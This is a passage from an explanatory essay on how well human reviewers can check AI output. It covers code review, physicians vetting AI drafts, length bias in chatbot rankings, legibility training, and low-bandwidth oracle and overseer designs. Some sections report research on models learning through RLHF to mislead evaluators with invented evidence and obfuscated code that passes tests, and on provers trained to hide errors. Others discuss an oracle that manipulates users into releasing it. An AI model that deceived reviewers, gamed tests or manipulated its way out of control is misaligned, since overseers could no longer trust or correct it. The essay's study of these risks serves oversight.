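Rahman and colleagues have clearer evidence that reviewers give each file less attention in larger changes. With each additional file, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by 8.7%, which compounds to a 60% reduction over ten additional files. Some of the files without comments may not have needed any.

*First Come First Served* (2022) gives better evidence that reviewers' attention runs out. Its controlled experiment used a five-file change with two planted bugs, in files of similar length. According to Rahman and colleagues, the 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. The amount of code was the same in both cases, so the difference cannot be due to longer changes containing different kinds of bugs. The effect of position is much smaller in Rahman's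 own records, where reviewers missed bugs in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project where reviewers caught a security defect with reviews where they missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change touched more directories (folders), and the number of directories was the best of the nine predictors the paper identified. They were more likely to catch one when the review took longer, but this may be because careful reviewers are both slower and better at finding defects.

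In an experiment with 28 developers, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) found that splitting a large change into several small ones did not increase the number of defects the developers caught. The paper's journal version cites *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) for the finding that reviewers perform significantly better on small changes. The two results are compatible because splitting a change does not reduce the total amount of code to read.

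Splitting did reduce the number of problems that developers wrongly reported. If it halved the false alarms of the reviewer from the first section without changing the catch rate, each verdict would carry 0.21 bits instead of 0.15.

### Doctors checking short drafts

In a 2025 study by Joshua Biro and colleagues, doctors did badly at catching errors in short texts, which suggests that length is not the main obstacle for reviewers. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, by Biro and Ratwani, describes the study, in which 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained errors: one had a misspelt medication name, one gave outdated vaccination advice, one understated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and one did not address the possibility of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of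 diabetes.

The physicians missed two thirds of the errors on average, and only one caught all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. Even so, 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, as PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* also reports.

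The study counted missed errors but not false alarms. We can still calculate the best case, in which a physician never objects to a sound draft. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. A physician who catches a third of those provides 0.18 of the 0.76 bits needed to know whether a draft is faulty, and 16% of the drafts that go out unchallenged are still faulty. These figures are rough because there were only four errors, all chosen by the researchers. Real drafts may contain fewer errors or more obvious ones.

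At least one of the errors was an omission. The draft about the child with ketoacidosis gave ordinary advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 physicians caught the error. To catch it, they had to reread the patient's message and think of the right diagnosis themselves. Cutting the draft to half its length would not have made this easier.

Biro and Ratwani also found omissions, the most common type of error in their test of two AI tools that write up consultations. The tools listened to scripted consultations and produced 44 draft notes with 127 errors. The physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

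Human review can work well on drafts of this kind. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person correcting a dictated note may have the recording or remember what they said, whereas the physicians with the portal messages had to supply the correct answer from their own medical knowledge.

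### When training makes errors harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the catch rate depends on what developers trained the AI to do, as well as on the reviewer and the text. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which takes 16 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to search the passage or rely on the argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own. Wen and colleagues measured how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs before and after RLHF:

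| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. With the first kind of reward, the evaluators' overall error rate in the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

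The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Both versions of the model invented evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

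The trained model's programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check one at a time) and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied on their own tests instead. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. This is the expected result of rewarding a model for passing the two simplest tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

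The models had only 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had little time, so we should not apply the percentages to current systems. The experiment matters more for the odds multiplier in the first section, which assumed that a reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to how the AI makes its own. Training an AI on reviewers' approval breaks that assumption, so a catch rate measured last year may be too high for this year's model.

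### Why longer answers win votes

Length can also affect a verdict directly, because people take it as a sign of quality. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model that learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, came to write long answers of lower quality. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that longer explanations make users more confident in an answer even when it is less accurate.

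In Oliveira and colleagues' own study, three evaluators scored answers from four chatbots. One question asked what bus passengers are entitled to when a trip is delayed. Le Chat answered it in 386 words, DeepSeek in 910, ChatGPT in 914 and Gemini in 1,551. Gemini's answer takes six and a half minutes to read. The study found no corresponding difference in quality, but across all the questions the evaluators tended to score long answers with many references highly. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer because "the response is too brief".

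Preferences of this kind distort rankings of chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors see two chatbots' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Rankings from such votes commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chatbot a strength and assumes that A beats B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the strengths. If voters favour length, a chatbot can gain strength by writing more. To correct for this, the people who compile the ranking can add a term for the difference in length:

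P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βx)), with x = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Suppose A and B are equally strong but A writes twice as much, so x is 1/3. If β is 1.2, A wins 60% of the votes, and the first formula would rank it higher. In the second, the length term accounts for A's entire lead, so the two rank equally. We can estimate β from the votes because the relative length of two chatbots' answers varies from question to question. Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, introduced corrections of this kind in 2024.

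Correcting for length can also remove an advantage that a long answer deserves, since some long answers win because they include a warning that the short ones left out. The correction estimates only which answer voters would have preferred at equal length, which may not be the right one.

### Padding and density

Two texts of the same length can differ widely in density, the amount of relevant information per word. Suppose somebody pads the 1,000-word report from the previous section to 2,000 words by restating its points. Reading it takes 8.4 minutes instead of 4.2. If the verdict is no better, the review bandwidth falls from 2.2 bits per hour to 1.1.

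Editing out padding also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers warn that a doctor may take longer to remove errors and extraneous text from an AI draft than to write the reply themselves, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time.

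Compressing a text saves less reading time than the cut in word count suggests. Suppose an editor reduces the 1,000-word report to 500 words without losing any of its 6,000 bits. If reading time depended only on the number of words, the short version would take 2.1 minutes. If it depended only on surprisal, at 24 bits per second, the short version would still take 4.2 minutes. The actual time is probably somewhere in between, because readers slow down at surprising words but also need some time for predictable ones.

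Repetition can also help a reviewer. If a police report gives one date for an arrest in the text and another in a timeline, the reader can see that one of them must be wrong. If the report had given only the wrong date, nothing else in it would have revealed the error. The participants in Friedman's experiment could find the planted errors only because the conclusion was partly redundant. Given only a "yes" or "no", they would have had to solve the problem themselves. Repetition doesn't help when the AI has copied the detail from an earlier page, because the copy will contain the same mistake.

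### Errors that fit their surroundings

Readers can miss a mistake in a single sentence even when they know the right answer. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described an example now called the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. People make this mistake even when warned that some questions contain errors. They are much more likely to notice the error if the question names Nixon instead.

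Moses is easy to miss because he resembles Noah in the ways that matter to the sentence. Both are old men from the Hebrew Bible connected with water and God's commands. Readers seem to check that a word roughly fits and then move on, so the size of an error is a poor guide to whether a reviewer will notice it. Suppose an assessment attributes a statement to a man's probation officer when it came from his social worker. An officer who knows the case may not notice that error, but would notice if the statement were attributed to the man's dentist.

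Language models' plausible errors are easy to miss for the same reason. More evidence can fix other failures, but here the reader already has the correct fact in memory and doesn't use it. Supplying the case file will not help unless something prompts the reader to check the output against it. A specific question such as "Who made this statement?" might prompt that check where a general instruction to look for errors would not.

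Whole answers can pass review in a similar way. In the last round of their study, Oliveira and colleagues asked the chatbots about things that do not exist. Gemini described the topics and outcomes of a fictitious summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, and gave credible references about related subjects. Le Chat explained what had changed in a fictitious UNESCO charter. Across the rounds, the evaluators often gave good scores to answers with outdated or irrelevant sources. They also disagreed about relevance when DeepSeek planned a journey to a meeting, with one giving it the lowest score, one a middling score and one the highest.

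This study is qualitative and had three evaluators from one university, so it provides no catch rate. The evaluators found the work exhausting. Some of the study's examples are debatable. In one, Gemini correctly said that the UNESCO charter did not exist and then listed other changes that UNESCO had made. Oliveira and colleagues treat the list as misleading speculation that all three evaluators failed to report, but the evaluators may have thought it was helpful.

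## Which kinds of structure make a text easier to check?

The officer could receive the 20-page police assessment as continuous prose, as a numbered list of claims, or as text that links every claim to the case file. All three might contain the same errors, but finding them could take very different amounts of work.

Researchers had hoped that AI explanations would help people and AI systems make better decisions together than either could alone, but this has rarely happened. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. The prime factors printed beside N in the first section are an example of an explanation that lets a person verify the answer.

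### Splitting a text into claims

Suppose the assessment becomes a list of 20 claims, and the officer checks each one against the case file. Each check is easier than judging the whole report, but small error rates add up. Say the officer catches a false claim 90% of the time, wrongly rejects a true one 2% of the time, and sends back any report with a rejected claim. The chance that a sound report survives is

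0.98²⁰ = 0.67

so the officer sends back a third of all sound reports, along with 93% of reports that contain one false claim. If a fifth of reports are faulty, the verdict on a report carries 0.19 bits. That is hardly more than the 0.15 bits from the reviewer in the first section, who caught only 60% of faults.

Rechecking the rejected claims would fix most of this. Suppose a colleague with the same error rates rechecks them independently, and a report goes back only if both people reject the same claim. The catch rate falls to 81%, but false alarms fall below 1%, and the verdict carries 0.46 bits of information. The colleague has little to recheck, because a sound report has only 0.4 rejected claims on average.

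Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove general limits for reviews in which a person checks a claim by asking a language model a series of smaller questions. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passed ones. Each check has some chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of these chances. More checks therefore protect against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail. They also leave the reviewer less effort for each check, so splitting helps only if each check becomes easy enough to compensate. The paper's simulations used language models in both roles, so they don't measure how reliably people carry out small checks.

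Experiments by Saunders and others in 2020 had discouraging results. Each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Some errors also don't belong to any single claim, such as the mismatched conclusions in Friedman's experiment. If the model left a witness out of the police assessment, the list of claims will leave out that witness too.

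### Linking claims to their sources

In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had language models write summaries of basketball games from tables of match statistics. For a number such as 30, the model writes a reference to the table cell that contains it, and a program fills in the value. Readers can hover over the number to see which cell it came from.

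Sixty people each judged four summaries, two with these links and two without. To create a faulty summary, the researchers swapped one reference for another whose value differed by at most 2. People found errors equally often with and without the links, but took 20% less time on average with them, which raises the review bandwidth by about a quarter. They also felt 5% more confident with the links, although they were no more accurate.

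This was a favourable case for links. When three of the researchers checked the references in 20 summaries by hand, over 99% pointed to the right cell. A simple program that searched the table for matching numbers reached only 35% to 46%, so adding good links afterwards is not trivial. The match statistics were also reliable, so a number from the right cell had to be correct.

The links let a reader check the numbers but not the words around them. A sentence can link correctly to a player's 30 points and wrongly claim that they decided the game. In the police assessment, a link to an interview would let the officer check within seconds that the man's sister said he had stopped drinking, but not whether he had actually stopped. Links can do harm if nobody opens them, because they make a text look well supported. The references seem to have had this effect on Oliveira's evaluators.

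### Marking where to look

Suppose one sentence in a 50-sentence report is wrong. A reviewer who checks the sentences in order will check 25.5 of them on average before finding it. Now suppose a program highlights five sentences, and the reviewer checks those first. If the highlights include the error 80% of the time, the average falls to

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (5 + 23) = 8 sentences

If the program highlights the five sentences at random, the average is still 25.5. A hurried reviewer who reads only the highlighted sentences would catch the error 80% of the time with the good highlights and 10% with the random ones.

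In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers had to correct short programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Highlighting the words with the highest surprisal, those to which the model gave a low probability, had no benefit over plain code. A model can choose among many good names for a function, so any particular name has a low probability without being a mistake. In one example, the highlights drew attention to a function's name rather than to a 1 that should have been −1.

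A second set of highlights marked the parts of the code that programmers were most likely to change. With these, the participants finished faster and made more targeted edits. But to predict the changes, Vasconcelos and colleagues had given the same programs to nine other programmers, six for each task, and recorded their edits. The highlights therefore showed where earlier reviewers had found problems. This shows that good highlights help, but a reviewer of a new output has no such record. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general predictor on large logs of programmers' edits.

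Another way to direct attention is to have a model write critiques of the text. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw these critiques. Unlike a highlight, a critique can give a reason that the reader can check, and it can point out something missing.

### Highlights that made wrong answers more convincing

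Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, combined highlights with links. They had language models mark the key facts in a question, and mark the same facts again wherever the answer used them, so readers could match the two by colour. In their experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to mathematics or reading questions, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them:

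| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Correct answers rejected | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. When half of the answers are wrong, a verdict carries 0.20 bits without highlights and 0.13 with them. Despite the time saved, review bandwidth falls from 11.4 to 9.7 bits per hour.

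If the two groups were about the same size, the catch rate fell by about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement on correct answers is only 0.9 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the highlights should still help in practice, because models are right more often than they are wrong. The highlights do raise overall accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. If a fifth are wrong, for example, students would judge 78.6% of answers correctly with highlights and 77.5% without them, but accepting every answer unread would be right 80% of the time. The highlights would also raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 8% to 12%.

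A highlight on "12 apples" shows that the answer took the number from the question, but not that multiplying by it was correct. The students may have treated the matching colours as a sign that the reasoning was sound. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from fact-checking, where explanations written by a language model made people more efficient but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

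### Showing one step at a time

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also used colours, with better results. In the study, 125 undergraduates each saw ten solutions to school mathematics problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive layouts. The first layout broke the text into coloured blocks, the second turned it into lines of pseudo-code (simplified program instructions), and the third drew a diagram with arrows between the quantities. All three kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and let readers step through the reasoning. Students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

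| Layout | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Coloured blocks | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The differences in time between pairs of layouts were not statistically significant. The scores in the first column are also less impressive than they look, because nine of every ten solutions were faulty. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, which is higher than the score for any layout. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment barely measured false alarms.

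The second column is better evidence, because a reviewer cannot find the wrong step just by rejecting everything. However, Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and time, so at least two of the three are probably misprints. The layouts also differed from plain text in several ways, so we cannot tell whether the colours, the summary or the step-by-step display made the difference.

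Colours helped here but did harm in Nguyen's experiment, perhaps because the students worked under different conditions. Zhou's students had to name the wrong step, had no time limit, and saw almost only faulty solutions, so they had good reason to keep looking. Nguyen's students could glance at the colours and accept an answer. Another possible reason is that Zhou's solutions contained planted mistakes, while Nguyen's answers contained the models' own. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately, but Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that supports the idea that the reader's task matters. Interfaces that made people think before relying on an AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did.

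The same structure can make a text easier to check and also mislead readers by making it look already checked. Nguyen's highlights made it quicker to trace a number back to the question, but they also made it easier to accept the answer without asking whether the calculation was right. A researcher who measured only speed or confidence would conclude that the highlights had worked.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

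Developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of adding structure to a finished text. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) after seeing the effects of rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model's solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

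Their remedy uses two language models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier reads each one and scores how likely it is to be correct. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. It stands in for a human reviewer at lower cost.

The prover is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, it earns a reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. Assigning these rewards requires a set of problems with known answers.

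Training runs in rounds, each starting with the verifier. The researchers train it to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. They use the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, with solutions in place of chatbots.

Next, the prover writes several solutions to each problem in each role, and the verifier scores them. In the version that worked best, the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution that scores no better than average gets a reward of −1. A solution that scores above average gets the difference as its reward if it suits the role, and the negative of the difference if it does not.

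Suppose the prover writes four solutions in the helpful role, with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Only the first is above the average of 2, and it earns 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The other three earn −1 even if they are correct, so a solution earns a positive reward only if it is correct and the weaker model scores it above average.

In the next round, the researchers add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data and retrain it from its starting point. Tricks that worked in the last round now tend to fail, so the sneaky prover has to find others. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones had subtler flaws, such as translating a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation, and the prover needed more and more training to find them.

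The verifier has to be smaller than the prover, but not too much smaller. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

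Kirchner's training differs from that in Wen's experiments, where rewarding models for human approval made their wrong answers more persuasive. In the helpful role, Kirchner's prover is not rewarded for a persuasive wrong answer, and the verifier is trained to detect deliberate deception. When Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded only the verifier's score, people's accuracy did not improve significantly, but this was a small pilot study.

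### Could people check the solutions?

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and gave 15,983 verdicts in total. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and worked for at most four hours to limit fatigue.

The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, the model solved considerably more problems than it had before the game began, but its solutions were only about as easy to judge as its original ones. The training thus avoided the usual loss of legibility.

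The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's accidental mistakes. The evidence on deliberate deception comes from the pilot study, in which ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call this study potentially flawed, because the contractors judged the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or become tired. If the result holds, the same training that makes accidental mistakes easier to find also produces a model that is good at hiding errors from people. OpenAI and Kirchner think such a model could help train other models to write critiques.

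### The accuracy given up for legibility

The legible model gained only about half as much accuracy as a model rewarded for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at 60% and 80% respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax. They measured it on one fairly easy set of problems with standardised solutions, so it could be larger or smaller elsewhere. They also suggest avoiding it by letting one model solve the problem without restrictions on how, and having a second model write up the solution for readers.

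Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a faithful translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. They also trained a sneaky translator to write convincing proofs of wrong answers, and a smaller verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for making it convincing.

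| | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The design nearly guarantees that the tax disappears, since a translator that copies the solver's answer is as accurate as the solver. Kim and Lee did not test whether people can check the translations, which is what matters for oversight. They observe only that the translations became shorter and more structured. The comparison may also exaggerate the tax. As Kim and Lee point out, the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could have lowered its score.

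### Following a model's reasoning

Many models now write out hundreds of tokens of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer might hope to use this trace as a ready-made explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring traces on two five-level scales, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same output.

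In the terms of the first section, poor legibility limits how much of the text the reader can understand, while poor coverage means the relevant information may not be in the text at all. A trace in a language the user can't read may have perfect coverage but no legibility, and a clear trace can be fully legible even if its reasoning is confused or unrelated to the final answer.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg and Sridhar, 2026) tested whether weaker models can use the traces of stronger ones. The study gave weaker models incomplete versions of 84,000 traces from 12 models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the task. Traces from the highest-performing and the most efficient models were the least useful. A likely reason is that a strong model can skip steps that a weaker reader needs. If so, shortening a trace to save reading time could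 make it harder to check.

The usefulness of a trace also predicted how well weak models could verify it in mathematics and logic, but less so when the trace depended on facts. A reader can work through a calculation on the page but has to look up a fact elsewhere. Roytburg and Sridhar's readers were language models, not people. Kirchner's results suggest that people can often check what a small model can, but only for school mathematics.

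Research cited by Zhang and colleagues has found that even a trace that is easy to follow may leave out what influenced the answer. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. In the police assessment, however, the officer could agree with every step of a clear argument that a man is likely to reoffend without learning that his postcode had changed the model's answer.

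## What does limiting an AI to a few possible answers achieve?

Developers could allow an AI to give only short answers instead of making long ones easier to follow. The officer who now receives 20 pages about a man's risk of reoffending would get "high", "medium" or "low", with no anecdotes or confident prose. The researchers who proposed such limits were more concerned with stopping a very capable AI from manipulating the people who read its answers than with saving reviewers' time.

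Researchers call an AI that can only answer questions an oracle. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists several proposals for keeping an oracle under control, such as allowing it to answer only "yes" or "no", or resetting it after every question. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) combines these two ideas in a design called the low-bandwidth oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is far more intelligent than its users, at least one message would get them to release it from its restrictions, and sending that message would earn it the highest possible reward.

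### A list of permitted answers

The oracle must choose its answer from a list L, and its designers have removed any answer that might lead to the oracle's release. If the list has |L| entries, an answer carries at most log₂|L| bits, so a choice among 1,024 companies carries at most 10 bits. This limit holds only if nothing else about the output can vary.

When the possible answers are a list of company names, the designers can look at every entry. For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length K of the shortest dangerous message and allowing any shorter message. If K is 20 bits, that allows 1,048,575 messages, counting the empty one. Few people would read them all, so safety depends on the estimate of K, and the paper gives no method for estimating it.

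Limiting an AI to a short list of answers doesn't guarantee safety, because even a list of two messages is dangerous if one of them is. A much longer list, such as a million company names, may be harmless.

The users also need a way to reward good answers. Suppose they want to know which company's shares will do best over the next week. They wait a week, rank the companies, and pay the oracle

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

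where r(o) is the rank of the company it named. With five companies, naming the best one earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

The oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. If rewards added up over many questions, the oracle could earn more reward by giving answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Twenty yes/no answers carry up to 20 bits, enough to pick out one message from a million.

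### When the answer changes the outcome

Investors who hear the oracle's answer may buy the shares it named and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The list includes a blank answer, ∅, for saying nothing, and the condition is

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

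The left side is the oracle's best-scoring answer if users didn't hear it, and the right side is its best-scoring answer when they do.

Suppose that, without any announcement, company A would rise by 3%, B by 2% and C by 1%. If naming a company adds half a percentage point to its rise, A rises the most whichever company the oracle names, so A is the best answer. If naming a company adds five points, C rises by 6% when the oracle names it, and beats A. Any company the oracle names will then rise the most, so every answer earns the full reward and the oracle's answer determines which company wins.

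Other answers lead people to prevent the predicted event. If the oracle predicts which of 100 bridges will fail first, engineers will repair that bridge and a different one will fail first. The oracle then loses its reward, even though its warning was correct and useful.

The other design in the paper, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this problem without limiting the length of answers. Usually, people read the oracle's answer only after it has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

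Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. After a public forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The oracle learned to forecast almost perfectly what profits would be without a public forecast, so its public forecasts stayed wrong. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would have done best to forecast 10.5 for that company, because the profit would then have been 10.5.

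### Two 5-bit answers to a 10-bit question

Suppose the users are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask Oracle A for the first five bits and Oracle B for the last five. According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, this is safe only if the users can check A's half before they run B.

Engineers looking for a leak in a pipeline with 1,024 sections could use two oracles this way. Oracle A names one of 32 stretches of pipe, the engineers pressure-test that stretch, and A gets its reward and shuts down. After A has shut down, oracle B names one of the 32 sections within that stretch.

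The users can't test half the combination of a lock that has 1,024 settings. They have to put the halves together before they can reward either oracle, so both rewards depend on what the complete message leads its readers to do. The users have vetted only 32 messages for each oracle, but these can form 1,024 pairs, and two messages that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

Limiting an AI to a few possible answers each time doesn't necessarily limit what its answers can convey together. The restriction works best for questions that split into parts whose answers reviewers can check one at a time.

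### Limiting what the reader sees

A related proposal limits the reader instead of the AI. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano considers a large group of helpers who answer a difficult question by splitting it into smaller ones. The helpers could be copies of one careful person, or models trained to imitate that person. Christiano worries about "attacks", messages that make a helper stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group.

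Adding more helpers makes up for occasional lapses but not for attacks. If ten copies of the same person read the same persuasive argument, it will persuade all ten. Christiano proposes splitting questions until no helper sees anything complex enough to contain an attack.

To measure complexity, Christiano imagines asking a person to pick a question at random. The complexity of a question Q is its surprisal, −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that the person picks Q. The smaller question "When did it happen?" is less complex than "Was it a cause of the Great Depression?", because it could also come up while answering thousands of other questions. Christiano calculates that if each question splits into 16 parts, each part must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original to be simpler than it. He expects someone to find a better definition.

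A low-bandwidth overseer is a reader who may see only inputs from a small finite set but can pass a sealed piece of text to another helper without looking at it. A high-bandwidth overseer can read as much as time allows, typically between 15 minutes and a day.

### How small is small enough?

Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries not containing an attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. If each number is the size of a set of possible inputs, choosing one input takes

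log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 27 bits

log₂ 10³⁰ ≈ 100 bits

That corresponds to very little text or image:

| | 27 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Random letters | 5 | 21 |
| Words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of ordinary English, at 6 bits a word | 4 | 16 |

An average reader reads 27 bits in about a second and 100 bits in about four seconds. In 15 minutes, a high-bandwidth overseer reads about 3,600 words, or more than 21,000 bits. The 20-page police assessment contains about 60,000 bits, so low-bandwidth overseers would have to split it into more than 2,000 pieces.

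The permitted inputs don't all have to be this short. The set could include a common ten-word question, but not every possible ten-word sentence.

Both numbers are guesses, but the smaller one can be tested. Christiano estimates that one person writing a query every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to reach 100 million. He also suspects that people who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If so, ten people could do an equivalent search in three weeks to five years. But they would learn only about attacks that people can think of, and the design is meant to resist an AI that may be far more inventive than people.

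### A lookup table in place of a person

If the number of possible inputs is finite, somebody could record the overseer's reply to each one and use the table instead of the overseer. This assumes that the overseer always gives the same reply to the same input. At 30 seconds per reply, 100 million replies would take one person about 420 working years. A large team could complete a table of that size, but no team could complete one for 10³⁰ inputs.

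This argument can be used to test the whole proposal. Anyone who thinks a table cannot do a task, however often the helpers consult it, should also think that low-bandwidth overseers cannot do it.

Yet a NAND gate, a basic component of computer chips, follows a table with only four rows, and enough copies of it can carry out any computation. Christiano hopes that human replies to simple questions could similarly serve as a "core" for reasoning, from which a large group could build sophisticated behaviour. He leaves open whether such a core exists for an overseer this limited. The NAND gate doesn't show that one does, because somebody still has to work out how to connect the copies.

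### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

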